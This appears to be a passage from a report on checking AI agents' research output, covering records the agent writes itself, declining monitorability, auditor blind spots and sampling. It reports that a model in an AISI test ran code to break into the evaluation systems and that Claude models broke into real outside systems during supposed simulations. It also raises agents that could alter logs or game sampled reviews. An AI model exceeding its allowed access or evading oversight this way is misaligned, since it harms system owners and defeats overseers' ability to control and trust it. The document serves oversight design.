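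### Records written by the agent under review

Records that an agent writes itself, such as a summary or a research log, can't be a check on that agent. The software that runs the agent can instead save the commands, file hashes and raw output where the agent has no write permission.

Developers need more than an instruction to enforce that restriction. In one AISI cybersecurity test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but an agent that persistent might also reach a poorly protected log.

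Developers can also save the reasoning that an agent writes while it works. This may explain a choice that the code only records, such as dropping half of the training dialogues, but it is becoming a less complete source. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

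Models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the AISI findings, reports that, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

An agent with this ability could choose between two test sets without writing down why. The script still has to name the file it loads, or the experiment can't run. Reviewers therefore have good reason to rely more on code, data and raw results as written reasoning becomes less informative. But these can't fully replace written reasoning, because a reviewer couldn't tell from the script alone whether the agent dropped the dialogues to save memory or because doing so improved the score.

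### Auditors with the same blind spots

Most teams will need AI models to read this many records, and those models miss things too. About 9% of the agent-written repositories that the automated auditor ReAgent passed were inconsistent with their reports. Many AI auditors also share training data, or even weights, with the agents they check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incomplete search that was later corrected. Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic had agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered them only while gathering records to share with METR, and they contained a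 fourth incident, from seven months earlier.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The case supports keeping complete records, since without them nobody could have found the fourth incident months later. It also shows that outside review can be useful even before the reviewers start, because preparing the records for METR exposed the gap. The clean result of the wider search is less certain. Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude also did the second stage of the review, so it may have overlooked problems in other transcripts that it also failed to recognize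 when it acted.

A team can measure some of these misses. AISI tested its automated monitor for cheating on cases that people had identified by hand and estimated how many the monitor missed. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This kind of test works for cheating that people can recognize, but it can't estimate how many cases both people and the monitor would miss.

### The appearance of rigor

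An assessment with a thousand working links looks thoroughly checked, so readers may trust its conclusion more than they should. The links show where the claims came from, as they would for a lucky resubmission in the Arcadia Impact runs, but they don't show that the claims together are enough to establish safety.

Unlike better links, reruns by other people answer part of this objection, because they confirm the numbers. A new experiment with its own prompts, scoring script and judge model tests more, because it doesn't inherit mistakes in the original ones. It is like the eleventh paper in the calculation if it also avoids the assumption that the other ten share. An assessment could list, for each important claim, whether anyone has compared it with the code, rerun the experiment or repeated it with independent materials, so that readers are less likely to assume a linked claim has been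 tested.

### Cost and sampling

People can't check everything. At one minute each, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged would take a person about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work. Rerunning experiments also uses computing power that the team could use for new research.

Random sampling keeps the reviewing time manageable. In a hypothetical program of 1,000 studies, a team picks 60 at random for people to check carefully. Bai and colleagues measured an average of 2.2 hours to review an interpretability project, and at that rate the 60 reviews take 132 hours. If the reviewers find no serious mismatch in the 60, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the studies have one that these reviewers would have caught. The team should draw the sample after the agents have finished, so that the agents can't take more care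 over the studies that people will read.

Random sampling is a good way to estimate how common errors are, but it can easily miss a particular error. If the whole assessment depends on one faulty study, a random sample of 60 has only a 6% chance of including it. So the team also needs to trace the assessment's main conclusion back to the few results that would change it if they were false, and have people check each one.
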